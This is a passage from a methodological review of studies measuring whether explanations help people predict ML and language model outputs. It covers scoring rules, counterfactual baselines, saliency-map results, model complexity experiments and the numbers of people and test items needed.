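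A fairer comparison holds precision fixed and measures how many cases people can predict with each explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with simulated users, programs that applied the explanations mechanically. They tuned the LIME user's threshold for making a prediction until its precision matched that of the anchor user. For one type of model, LIME then covered 21.6% of the income data and anchors covered 10.7%, while on the loan data LIME covered 12.2% and anchors covered 28.6%. Neither method was better overall. However, setting the threshold required the test answers, so no real person could have used LIME this well.

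Researchers can also treat every refusal as a mistake, which has the opposite bias. Hong and Roth did this when using language models as predictors. In one condition, the predictor attempted 56.6% of the items without explanations and 91.4% with them. Its score rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, a gain of 33 points, but its accuracy on the items it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. Scoring each refusal as a coin flip would give a gain of about 16 points. The gain is therefore 4, 16 or 33 points depending on how refusals are treated, and most of the 33-point gain comes from the predictor attempting more items.

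### Scoring only the predictable follow-ups

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied selective scoring to language models' written explanations. Suppose a model answers that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks, and explains that bears are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader should expect it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks too. If the explanation had been only that omnivores eat meat, the reader could not infer from it how the model would answer about pigs and chopsticks.

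The method has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write follow-up questions (ten per explanation for the yes/no questions in a dataset called StrategyQA).
3. Crowd workers judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each follow-up and, if so, which answer. The researchers discard any follow-up for which it implies none.
4. The model answers the remaining follow-ups, and the researchers compare its answers with the workers' predictions.

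If C* is the set of follow-ups that remain, the two measures are:

precision = (follow-ups in C* where the prediction matches the model's answer) / (all follow-ups in C*)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of follow-ups in C*)

Chen and colleagues calculated similarity in three ways, two based on shared words and phrases and one on numerical representations of the sentences. Generality is meant to reward explanations that apply widely. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" applies to a wider variety of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

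On StrategyQA, precision averaged 79.8%, ranging from 76.8% to 83.9% depending on the model and the kind of explanation. That average covers only the 58.7% of follow-up questions that workers judged predictable. Out of every 100 follow-ups, workers predicted about 47 correctly and 12 wrongly, and the researchers dropped the other 41. The full set already favoured predictable questions, because the prompt had asked for questions whose answers one could "confidently guess".

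This rule doesn't penalize an explanation for being so vague that it implies almost nothing. If the explanation supports a single prediction and that prediction is right, its precision is 100%. Generality doesn't correct for this, because it measures how varied the remaining follow-up questions are and ignores how many there are. An explanation that leaves two very different questions scores higher than one that leaves ten similar ones. An explanation can also score well on generality while misleading people about every question, and precision and generality were essentially uncorrelated in the data.

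Annotators can disagree about whether an explanation makes a model's answer to a new question predictable. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this made the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" predictable, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues tightened the instructions in response, but agreement between annotators on StrategyQA was still only moderate.

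Precision also has no baseline, because nobody predicted the models' answers to the follow-ups without seeing the explanations. The 79.8% therefore doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If they did about as well on the follow-ups, someone who knew all the correct answers could have scored about 76% without reading any explanations, by predicting the correct answer every time.

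One of the study's checks suggests that the workers were following the explanations, even bad ones, rather than simply giving correct answers. When the researchers made a model argue for the wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Readers may still learn more about the world than about the model from a good explanation, since a true explanation leads them to correct answers, which a competent model will usually give too. Against that worry, explanations that people rated as more factually correct and coherent were no more precise than the others.

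### Repeating the model's first answer

In counterfactual tests, people have already seen the model's answer to the original input, so they can take another shortcut and predict the same answer for the edited input. If edits change the model's answer in a fraction f of cases, this strategy has an accuracy of 1 − f. When the edits are small and rarely change the answer, it can be more accurate than careful reasoning.

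Hong and Roth varied the edits deliberately. They took 50 yes/no questions from StrategyQA and paired each with seven follow-ups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote one follow-up freely. The other four came from specific edits:

- A presupposition flip adds an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer.
- Added context puts relevant facts into the question.
- A word substitution swaps a key term for a related one.
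- A changed quantifier turns, for example, "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

The 28 volunteers had to predict yes or no every time. The first column of figures below shows how often repeating the original answer would have been correct. It covers the full question sets instead of the 50 questions people saw, so the comparison is approximate.

| Type of follow-up | Score for repeating the first answer | People without explanations | People with explanations |
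|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 47.5% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 48.3% | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 46.6% | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | 65.1% | 76% | 82% |
| Word substitution | 59.9% | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantifier | 60.3% | 82% | 84% |
| All types, as reported | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With 100 questions of each type, people got 430 right without explanations and 445 with them. Overall accuracy with explanations is therefore 63.6%, slightly above the reported 63.4%. Either way, the gain is about 2 points, and whether a gain that small could be due to chance depends on the size of the study.

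Accuracy depended far more on the type of question than on the explanations. Without explanations, it ranged from 36% to 82% across question types, and it was highest on the three types where the model most often kept its first answer. The written guidelines had suggested predicting that the answer would stay the same, giving "same conditions, same answer" as a typical pattern of reasoning. Many participants did this when the follow-up was close to a paraphrase, and said that the explanation only confirmed what they already thought.

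Whether explanations improved accuracy also depended on the choice of follow-ups. With explanations, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points on the three types that language models wrote freely, but rose by an average of 4 points on the four specific edits.

One possible reason is that many of the explanations were irrelevant to the freely written follow-ups. Hong and Roth adapted the prompt for these follow-ups from Chen and colleagues, but in Hong and Roth's version the question writer saw only the model's yes or no, not its reasons, so nothing steered the follow-ups towards what the explanations said.

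The presupposition flips show a different problem. One original question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model said no. The follow-up asks about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The model's explanation had mentioned that Oscars have different shapes and weights from pins, that they are awards, and that bowling would damage them. The edit removes only the first objection, and a reader can't tell which one determined the model's answer. On flips in general, explanations raised people's accuracy from 36% to 40%. That raw gain is among the largest in the table, but it still left people less accurate than a coin toss.

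Researchers could choose follow-ups so that the model changes its answer on exactly half, which would make always predicting the first answer right only 50% of the time. This has the same drawbacks as balancing by correctness. Most small changes to an input probably don't change a model's output, so people would see a model that changes its answer far more often than the one they use. Separate accuracies for changed and unchanged answers would again be more informative than a single score, because they would show whether an explanation merely makes people predict the first answer more or less often. Both effects occur when language models are the predictors. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations reduced the number of changes that predictors wrongly expected by a third to a half, whereas Hong and Roth found that explanations made predictors less likely to repeat the first answer.

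### Which changes to an input make a fair test

Mayne and colleagues raise three objections to the counterfactuals in earlier work.

Many edits to inputs are too small. If researchers change only one feature of a patient's record at a time, they cannot test whether an explanation conveys how the model combines features, such as treating high blood pressure as a risk only in older patients.

Other edits produce inputs that make no sense. Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one concept at a time. It changed the age of a breast cancer patient from her sixties to between 30 and 39, but still listed her menopause as having come at 40 or later. Another edit gave an employee an executive position with an entry-level salary. A model's answer about an impossible patient is little evidence of how it treats real ones, and failing to predict that answer is hardly a flaw in an explanation.

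Their remaining objection is to follow-ups that depend on outside knowledge, and their example comes from Chen and colleagues. A model answers that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on the other side, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The expected prediction is yes, since a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram. But to predict this, a person has to know what a dollar bill weighs and assume that the model uses the same figure. If the model uses half a gram instead, it will answer no, which is consistent with its explanation, yet the person's wrong prediction will count against the explanation. This example matters more than a single bad test item would, because it was one of the demonstrations in the prompt that showed language models what kind of follow-up to write.

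Chen and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They note that a model might not regard pigs as omnivores, and could then deny that pigs use chopsticks without contradicting itself. They still told people to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes about every follow-up would take too long. A stronger reason for allowing this is that nobody can apply an explanation to a new case without some knowledge of their own, and a test that excluded all of it would leave little besides near-copies of the original question. People who rely on a model also have to guess what it believes. Still, the objection is a sound criticism of what the score means, because if the aim is to judge the explanation, a failure over the weight of a dollar bill should not count against it. Researchers could ask the model about such facts separately, at least for the items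 that people got wrong.

For six of their seven datasets, Mayne and colleagues used real records as counterfactuals instead of editing records, so every counterfactual describes a plausible person. For each record, they looked for others that differed from it in at most two features, after grouping numbers such as age into bands. They also required a mixture of true labels around each record, which is different from balancing by whether the model is right.

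This answers the complaint about nonsensical inputs more fully than the complaint about small edits, since it changes at most two features out of a dozen, only one more than the methods they criticise. It also suits tables better than free text. When they repeated the test for one model with limits of one, three and five features, explanations helped less as the limit rose. They consider this natural, since an explanation of one case should be most informative about similar cases. But researchers can therefore make explanations look better by testing close to the original, and users who need to predict the model on quite different cases should expect less help than the main result suggests.

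*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* avoids edits in another way, by pairing two existing questions about the same passage of text. People wrote both questions, so they are coherent, and nobody chose the second with the explanation in mind. However, the explanation may be irrelevant to the second question. It might explain why the model gave a certain date, for example, when the second question is about who poisoned whom.

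The right inputs depend on what the prediction is for, so none of these methods settles which ones to use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that a model's users and developers should decide which counterfactuals they care about. A hospital might choose pairs of patients its doctors actually compare. Results from edited trivia questions can't substitute for results on those pairs, however carefully researchers make the edits.

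### The same saliency methods on three sets of images

The choice of dataset can determine which explanations appear to work, even when the method of picking test items is sound. Colin and colleagues tested six saliency methods on the three tasks described earlier. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 for each task: roughly 30 for each method, 30 with no explanation and 30 with the placebo map. Participants could look back at the training images during the tests, so they had less to remember.

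The table shows the average accuracy over the three tests and, in brackets, the difference from the group that had no explanation. Plain saliency maps record how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages these maps over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. Gradient × Input multiplies each sensitivity by the pixel's value. Occlusion covers parts of the image to see how the output changes.

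| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Plain saliency | 65.6% (+4.0) | 84.8% (+9.6) | 60.0% (+0.1) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (+9.5) | 83.4% (+8.3) | 58.7% (−1.3) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (+12.4) | 85.0% (+9.8) | 55.6% (−4.4) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (+20.9) | 82.6% (+7.4) | 53.7% (−6.3) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (+13.3) | 82.6% (+7.4) | 55.4% (−4.5) |
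| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (+4.1) | 79.6% (+4.5) | 56.7% (−3.2) |

Grad-CAM ranked first on the huskies and last on the foxes, while plain saliency did the reverse. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation on the huskies. Plain saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better on the leaves, and no method was on the foxes. A team that tested only the huskies could have concluded that saliency maps work and that Grad-CAM is the one to use, whereas testing only the foxes would have led it to conclude that the maps are useless.

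Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not which features of those parts matter, the same difficulty that Baer and colleagues' participants had with highlighted curves. For the husky images, location is enough, because a map that highlights the background reveals the rule. A map that highlights a fox's ears does not show whether their shape, colour or size mattered. In support of this explanation, the researchers found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The usual automated faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would help people.

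The explanation is plausible, but three tasks that differ in several other ways are too few to establish it. The balancing may also have contributed to the failure on the foxes. To find enough errors for a balanced test, Colin and colleagues picked two species that the classifier often confused. On those images its output is unrelated to the species, so people have to work out what causes its mistakes. The husky classifier was also wrong on half of the test images, but its mistakes followed an obvious rule about the background. The fox classifier's mistakes may follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 training images, even with a map.

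The researchers did not try to balance the leaf items, because they did not expect crowd workers to know any botany. But participants could have learned some during the experiment. If the classifier was usually right, a map that drew attention to the veins or edge of a leaf could have taught them to tell the two families apart. They would then have predicted the classifier well without learning anything specific to it.

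## How the model's complexity affects the result

Heat maps may have failed with Colin and colleagues' fox classifier partly because the classifier's behaviour was too complex to learn from a few images. Other studies use task models ranging from a formula with two terms to a language model with billions of parameters, so an explanation that works in one study may be useless in another. To find out how much of this difference is due to complexity, researchers have to define complexity and then vary it while holding other things fixed.

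### What makes a model complex

The word covers at least five properties:

- **Number of inputs.** A formula for the price of an apartment may use two facts about it or eight.
- **Length of the rules.** A model made of if-then rules may have two of them or 5,000.
- **Number of calculation steps.** This can vary from one input to the next. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a decision tree in which one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32, because the second follows a path twice as deep.
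- **Interactions between features.** In a linear formula, an extra bathroom adds the same amount to every price. In a model with interactions, the amount might depend on how many bedrooms there are.
- **Breadth of behaviour.** A film classifier does one job, but a language model may answer questions about law, arithmetic and football.

A model can be complex in one way and simple in another. A linear formula with a thousand inputs has no interactions between them, while a tiny neural network can have strong interactions between just two inputs.

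### Why comparing two models can mislead

Asking some people to predict a simple model and others a complex one can give misleading results, because the complex model will often be more accurate. Accuracy alone makes a model easier to predict for someone who just gives the answer they think is correct. Suppose the simple model is right 70% of the time, the complex one 90% and the person 85%, with two possible answers and independent errors. By the agreement formula given earlier, a person who ignores both models will match the simple one on 64% of items and the complex one on 78%, so the complex model will appear 14 percentage points easier to simulate.

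One model may also give the same output more often than the other, which makes its outputs easier to guess. Researchers can deal with both problems by making the models give identical outputs, or by using models that are always right and balancing how often each output appears.

### Apartment prices with identical predictions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, made the outputs identical. They ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in total and registered their hypotheses before each one. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. One version of the model used two features:

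price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, for the main comparison, chose only apartments for which the two versions' rounded predictions matched.

Half of the participants who had a model saw its coefficients, while the rest saw only which features it used. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. In the first experiment, 998 people saw one of these four displays and another 252 had no model. Those with a model studied ten apartments along with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

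As the researchers had expected, people made the smallest errors in guessing the model's predictions when they could see the coefficients of the two-feature model. An unplanned analysis found that people who could see the coefficients of the eight-feature model made the largest errors. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, the same two conditions produced the smallest and largest errors.

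The published test statistics are enough to roughly estimate the differences between the groups. The table gives each difference as a change in simulation error, measured in standard deviations of participants' average errors. A negative number means that people predicted the model better.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the coefficients of the two-feature model | −0.63 | −0.76 |
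| Showing the coefficients of the eight-feature model | +0.18 | +0.31 |
| Going from two features to eight, coefficients hidden | +0.28 | +0.17 |
| Going from two features to eight, coefficients visible | +1.10 | +1.25 |

Visible coefficients, a kind of explanation, made people much better at predicting the small model but somewhat worse at predicting the larger one. The harm is less certain than the benefit, because it is smaller and nobody predicted it, but it appeared in both experiments. People must have found the larger model's eight coefficients too laborious or confusing to use, since they are all anyone needs to calculate the prediction. People who saw no coefficients could still get a rough sense of the prices from the examples and from seeing the model's prediction after every guess.

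The two versions made the same predictions, so accuracy and guessability can't explain the difference. But the versions differed in more than their number of features. The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which the researchers thought people might have seen as a mistake. A different set of eight features might have done less harm.

A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people learned the two-feature formula rather than just reading it off the screen. When participants estimated each new apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction, those who had seen the two coefficients on earlier apartments came closer to the model's prediction than other participants did.

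### Following a model into its mistakes

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's predicted price. But those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients.

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could correct a large error. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overvalues such apartments because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it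 at $1.5 million.

On the invented apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The 2021 revision of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports that those who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average. On the real apartment, people who could see the coefficients also made worse estimates of the selling price. Both results recurred in the second experiment. In a study that measured only simulation error, the visible two-feature model would have looked like a clear success.

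The researchers suggest that the coefficients may have distracted people from the odd layout, or that people may have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen. People who saw the coefficients had guessed the model's high price fairly well, while those who didn't had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange combination of rooms. The model was linear and had no interaction term to do this, so the assumption made them worse at predicting the model, but it may have helped them price the apartment.

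In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's predictions. This time, showing the coefficients did no detectable harm. Participants had already looked closely at each apartment, and the number on their screen was their own first estimate; either of these differences could explain the change.

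The fourth experiment tested the attention explanation with 800 people and only the two-feature model. Participants did not have to guess the model's predictions, which removed that source of anchoring. The experiment used two invented apartments, the earlier one and another with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a message in red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account.

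Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices when they saw the coefficients, so the effect can occur without anchoring on a guess. With the warning, the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer significant for either apartment. That alone is weak evidence that the warning reduced the effect, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one can differ very little. If both comparisons were about equally precise, the warning reduced the effect of visible coefficients by about 2.6 standard errors for the first apartment, which is unlikely to be chance, but by only 1.3 for the second, which could easily be chance.

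The effect of the warning also doesn't establish that inattention was the cause. Two coefficients and a subtraction are not much information to take in. People may have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted the price anyway, because they could see how it was calculated and the sum looked sensible. A message telling them to take the layout into account would correct that mistake too. The experiment supports the researchers' suggestion that systems should flag unusual cases, but it doesn't show why people made the mistake.

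### Longer rules cost time more clearly than accuracy

The apartment study compared models with two and eight features, but it did not separate the number of inputs from the length of the calculation. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to separate several kinds of complexity within one type of model, the decision set. A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules, for example that if a patient has certain symptoms, then the patient should get one of two classes of drug.

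Participants advised on meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so they couldn't use what they knew about food or illness. The rules they had to apply stayed on the screen throughout. In a simulation question, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In a verification question, they checked whether a suggested recommendation fitted. In a counterfactual question, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would alter the verdict.

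The researchers recruited 900 crowd workers for six experiments, but kept only the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over a single answer. Each effect in the table is the fitted effect of one added unit multiplied by the range tested. Times are for correct answers only.

| What increased | Range | Added time, meals | Added time, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 to 10 | 8 seconds | 9 seconds |
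| Options in each rule's output | 2 to 5 | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Intermediate concepts | 1 to 5 | 24 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Repeated mentions of the alien's features | 2 to 5 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |

Adding intermediate concepts (combinations of conditions that recur in the rules) slowed people down most, and the effect was statistically significant for both meals and medicines. Lage and colleagues write that the number of rules and the length of the output had significant effects only for meals, but their table shows significant effects only for medicines. Repetition had no significant effect for either.

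People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a recurring combination was written out in full each time than when it had its own name. The researchers had expected names to make the rules easier to follow. Looking up a definition may take longer than reading one long line. The concepts were new to participants and appeared in only a few rules, so a name might still help where people use it often.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think the effects therefore appeared in response time instead. They had also removed the people most likely to make mistakes. Each extra option in a rule's output did lower the odds of a correct answer by 11% for meals and 13% for medicines, but this was not significant after correction for the large number of tests.

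The kind of question affected accuracy much more than the model's complexity did. In the experiments on model size, the odds of a correct answer were about 80% lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions. The counterfactual questions had an extra step, since people had to judge a recommendation before and after the change. Still, the difference shows that accuracy could fall in this setting, so the lack of a clear effect of complexity can't be explained just by the questions being too easy.

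### Counting the steps in different kinds of model

Slack and colleagues looked for a measure of complexity that would apply to any model. They counted the operations a computer performs to produce one output, and tested whether people became slower and less accurate as the count rose. Each of their 1,000 crowd workers worked through three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) and a neural network with three hidden nodes. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

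The researchers controlled for accuracy by using models that were always right, and for guessability by using invented data with meaningless labels such as "a" and "b". Each person calculated the model's output for one input, then predicted the output for a slightly changed input. Half of the correct answers were "yes" and half of the changes altered the output, so neither guessing nor repeating the first answer could score more than 50% on average.

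| | Original input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

Most researchers would expect this ranking, but it is hard to attribute to the number of operations. The counts for logistic regression and the neural network did not overlap, so Slack and colleagues could not separate the effect of the count from that of the type of model. Decision trees were the only type for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The networks also needed far more operations than logistic regression, but people were not significantly less accurate at predicting their outputs for the original input.

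The models were also displayed differently. People followed arrows on a diagram for the tree, but for the other two models they filled in a worksheet of multiplications and additions, with a page for each layer of the network. The count also treats easy and hard steps alike. It includes checking at every branch of the tree whether the path has ended, which a program has to do but a person sees at once on the diagram. Multiplying −218 by 0.2 takes a person much more effort. A better measure would weight each step by how hard it is for a person.

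The changed inputs were a harder test of the worksheets. People saw their earlier calculations, including any mistakes, but had no blanks to redo them. On the neural network, they did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A single uncorrected test would have given a p-value of about 0.03.

### Models that nobody can calculate

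Some people took more than half an hour to work through a network with three hidden nodes. A language model performs billions of operations for every word it produces, so nobody will ever predict one by following its steps, and a model with ten times as many operations is no harder to predict this way. Much smaller text models can also be hard to predict. Crowd workers in Arora and colleagues' study struggled even with a linear classifier of hotel reviews.

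The results on decision sets may carry over better, because researchers also use decision sets to approximate models that are too complex to show. The rules then serve as an explanation, so the finding that intermediate concepts slow people down is about reading explanations. That finding may well hold for a language model's written reasons, which people also have to read and apply. But people who apply an approximate explanation perfectly will still mispredict the model wherever the explanation differs from it.

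Complexity also includes breadth, the range of questions a model can answer. Someone who can't calculate a language model's answer has to generalise from other answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Participants predicted only whether the model would be right, not its exact answer, and they saw no explanations.

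For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model, BERT, to predict. Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer is more likely to change people's minds than a right one. If a model fails an easy question, people doubt that it can answer a harder one, but if it gets the easy question right, their estimate barely changes.

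Someone who answers a hard question correctly can usually be expected to answer easier or similar ones, but the same inference can be wrong for a language model. One of the tested models, Llama-2, correctly answered an economics question about the marginal propensity to consume and then failed a sum of small whole numbers. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed a nearly identical question. Newer models rarely fail at such simple questions, but people will be misled in the same way wherever a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

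Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can get more of people's questions wrong. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks it equal numbers of questions in each, it will answer two-thirds of them correctly. The first model will answer every question correctly, because its user gives it only arithmetic.

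To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. A model scores higher when people have high confidence in it where it is right and low confidence where it is wrong. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and the other models scored between 0.466 and 0.528. When the researchers weighted wrong answers 99 times as heavily, to represent a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last.

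The gap in the second result is smaller than the change in rank suggests. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. With that weighting, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. In effect, people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and their table has no margins of error, so a gap this small might be noise. People also didn't know which model they were judging, and they might expect different things of GPT-4 if they did. The example of the two calculators proves that a better model can do worse in use, but the data are only weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

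Other work supports this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Carlini in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting where GPT-4 would succeed, and another study in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for a language model. In that paper's own experiment, people's predictions of an AI's choices were closer to what humans choose than to what the AI chose.

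An accurate explanation of why a language model gave one answer may not stop a reader from assuming that the model is equally good at everything related. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* proposes describing a model by a profile of its abilities instead, which might help people predict where it will succeed. Such a profile would cover the model's range of abilities, but it would do little to help people predict which wrong answer the model will give when it fails.

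### When a task is too easy or too hard

If people can already predict a very simple model almost perfectly, an explanation has little room to improve their accuracy (a ceiling effect). With a very complex model, people may have to guess even with an explanation (a floor effect). In both cases the simulation gain is close to zero, even if the same kind of explanation would help people predict a moderately complex model.

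In a task with two equally likely answers, suppose that people can work out a share k of the items and guess the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

Rearranging the formula gives k as twice the accuracy minus 1. On Slack and colleagues' original inputs, k is 54% for the decision tree, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. On the network's changed inputs, k is only 7%. These figures are rough because the formula ignores people who confidently apply a wrong method, but they show that an accuracy of 54% reflects little knowledge.

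Guessing also hides part of any improvement. An explanation that lets people work out an extra 10% of the items raises their accuracy by only 5 points, because they would have guessed half of those items correctly anyway. The normalised gain corrects for the limited room to improve when accuracy is already high, but it can't correct for a task that is too hard for the explanation to help.

Other measures can detect effects that accuracy misses. Lage and colleagues found effects of complexity on response time that hardly appeared in accuracy, so explaining a simple model might save people time without making them more accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured errors in dollars, which gives credit for partial knowledge. Someone who has learned that bathrooms matter a lot, but not exactly how much, will make smaller errors, but a yes-or-no test might not show the difference.

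A result near the floor has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. The explanation may lack the information people need, or people may be unable to use the information it contains. Researchers can tell which applies by estimating how well an ideal reader would do, much as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did when they trained a neural network on the explanations they had given people. For the apartment model with eight visible coefficients, an ideal reader would make almost no error, so people did poorly because the explanation was hard to use. For the fox classifier, nobody has shown that even an ideal reader of the heat maps could have done well.

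Testing several levels of complexity in one study is a more direct safeguard. In the apartment experiments, showing the coefficients was clearly helpful with two features but somewhat harmful with eight. If the effect changes gradually, it is zero at some number of features in between, and a study that used only that number would have found no effect.

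## How many people and how many test items are needed

A study can also miss a real effect because it has too few people or too few items for them to predict. Adding people cannot make up for a shortage of items. Papers often emphasise the total number of answers instead of these two numbers, which makes a study look larger than it is.

### Why 2,000 answers are not 2,000 independent facts

Suppose 30 people, in two groups of 15, each predict a task model's output on the same 67 items, giving 2,010 answers in total. If these answers were independent, the study would have a good chance of detecting a gain of 6 percentage points.

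Someone who predicts one item well tends to predict the others well too, so the 67th answer from one person gives less information about people in general than the first answer from someone new. If the group that sees explanations happens to include three unusually capable people, they raise its score on every item.

Different people's answers to the same item are also correlated. An explanation may make one item easier and leave another as hard as before. If the researchers happen to choose too many items that the explanation makes easier, the whole explained group will do better on them, and the study will overestimate how much explanations help. Testing more people on the same items will not correct this error.

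The variance of the measured gain shows how much each of these matters. It describes how widely the result would vary if the researchers repeated the study many times with new people and new items. For two groups of N people who answer the same I items:

variance of the gain = 2P/N + T/I + 2R/(NI)

P is the variance between people in how well they predict, and T is the variance in the explanation's effect from item to item. R is the residual variance, from everything else that makes an answer right or wrong, such as a lucky guess. P and R are doubled because each group has its own people and its own guesses. Item difficulty cancels out because a hard item lowers both groups' scores.

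Take these illustrative values, in percentage points squared:

- P = 64, so people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points.
- T = 100, so the explanation's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across items. If it adds 5 points on average, its effect lies between −5 and +15 on about two-thirds of items.
- R = 2,275, the variance of a single answer that has a 65% chance of being right (0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, converted to percentage points squared).

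For the study of 30 people, the three terms are 8.53 + 1.49 + 4.53 = 14.55. If the answers were independent, only the last term would remain, and the study would be likely to detect a true gain of about 6 points. Because they are not independent, the 2,010 answers provide about as much information as 625 independent ones, and the true gain would have to be nearly 11 points for the study to be likely to detect it.

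### Detecting a 5-point gain

The square root of the variance is the standard error. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of repeated studies to pass that threshold, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gain that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, is therefore:

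minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √variance

To detect a 5-point gain, a study must keep the variance of its estimate at or below (5/2.8)², or 3.19. With 60 items and 134 people per group, the variance is 0.955 + 1.667 + 0.566 = 3.188, just under the limit. With 30 items, the T/I term alone is 3.33, so the variance is over the limit however many people take part.

| Items | People needed per group | Total answers |
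|---|---|---|
| 30 | No number is enough | |
| 40 | about 350 | about 28,000 |
| 60 | about 134 | about 16,000 |
| 100 | about 79 | about 16,000 |
| 200 | about 56 | about 22,000 |

Smaller gains are much harder to detect. Detecting a 2-point gain would require at least 197 items, and even with 400 items it would require more than 500 people per group.

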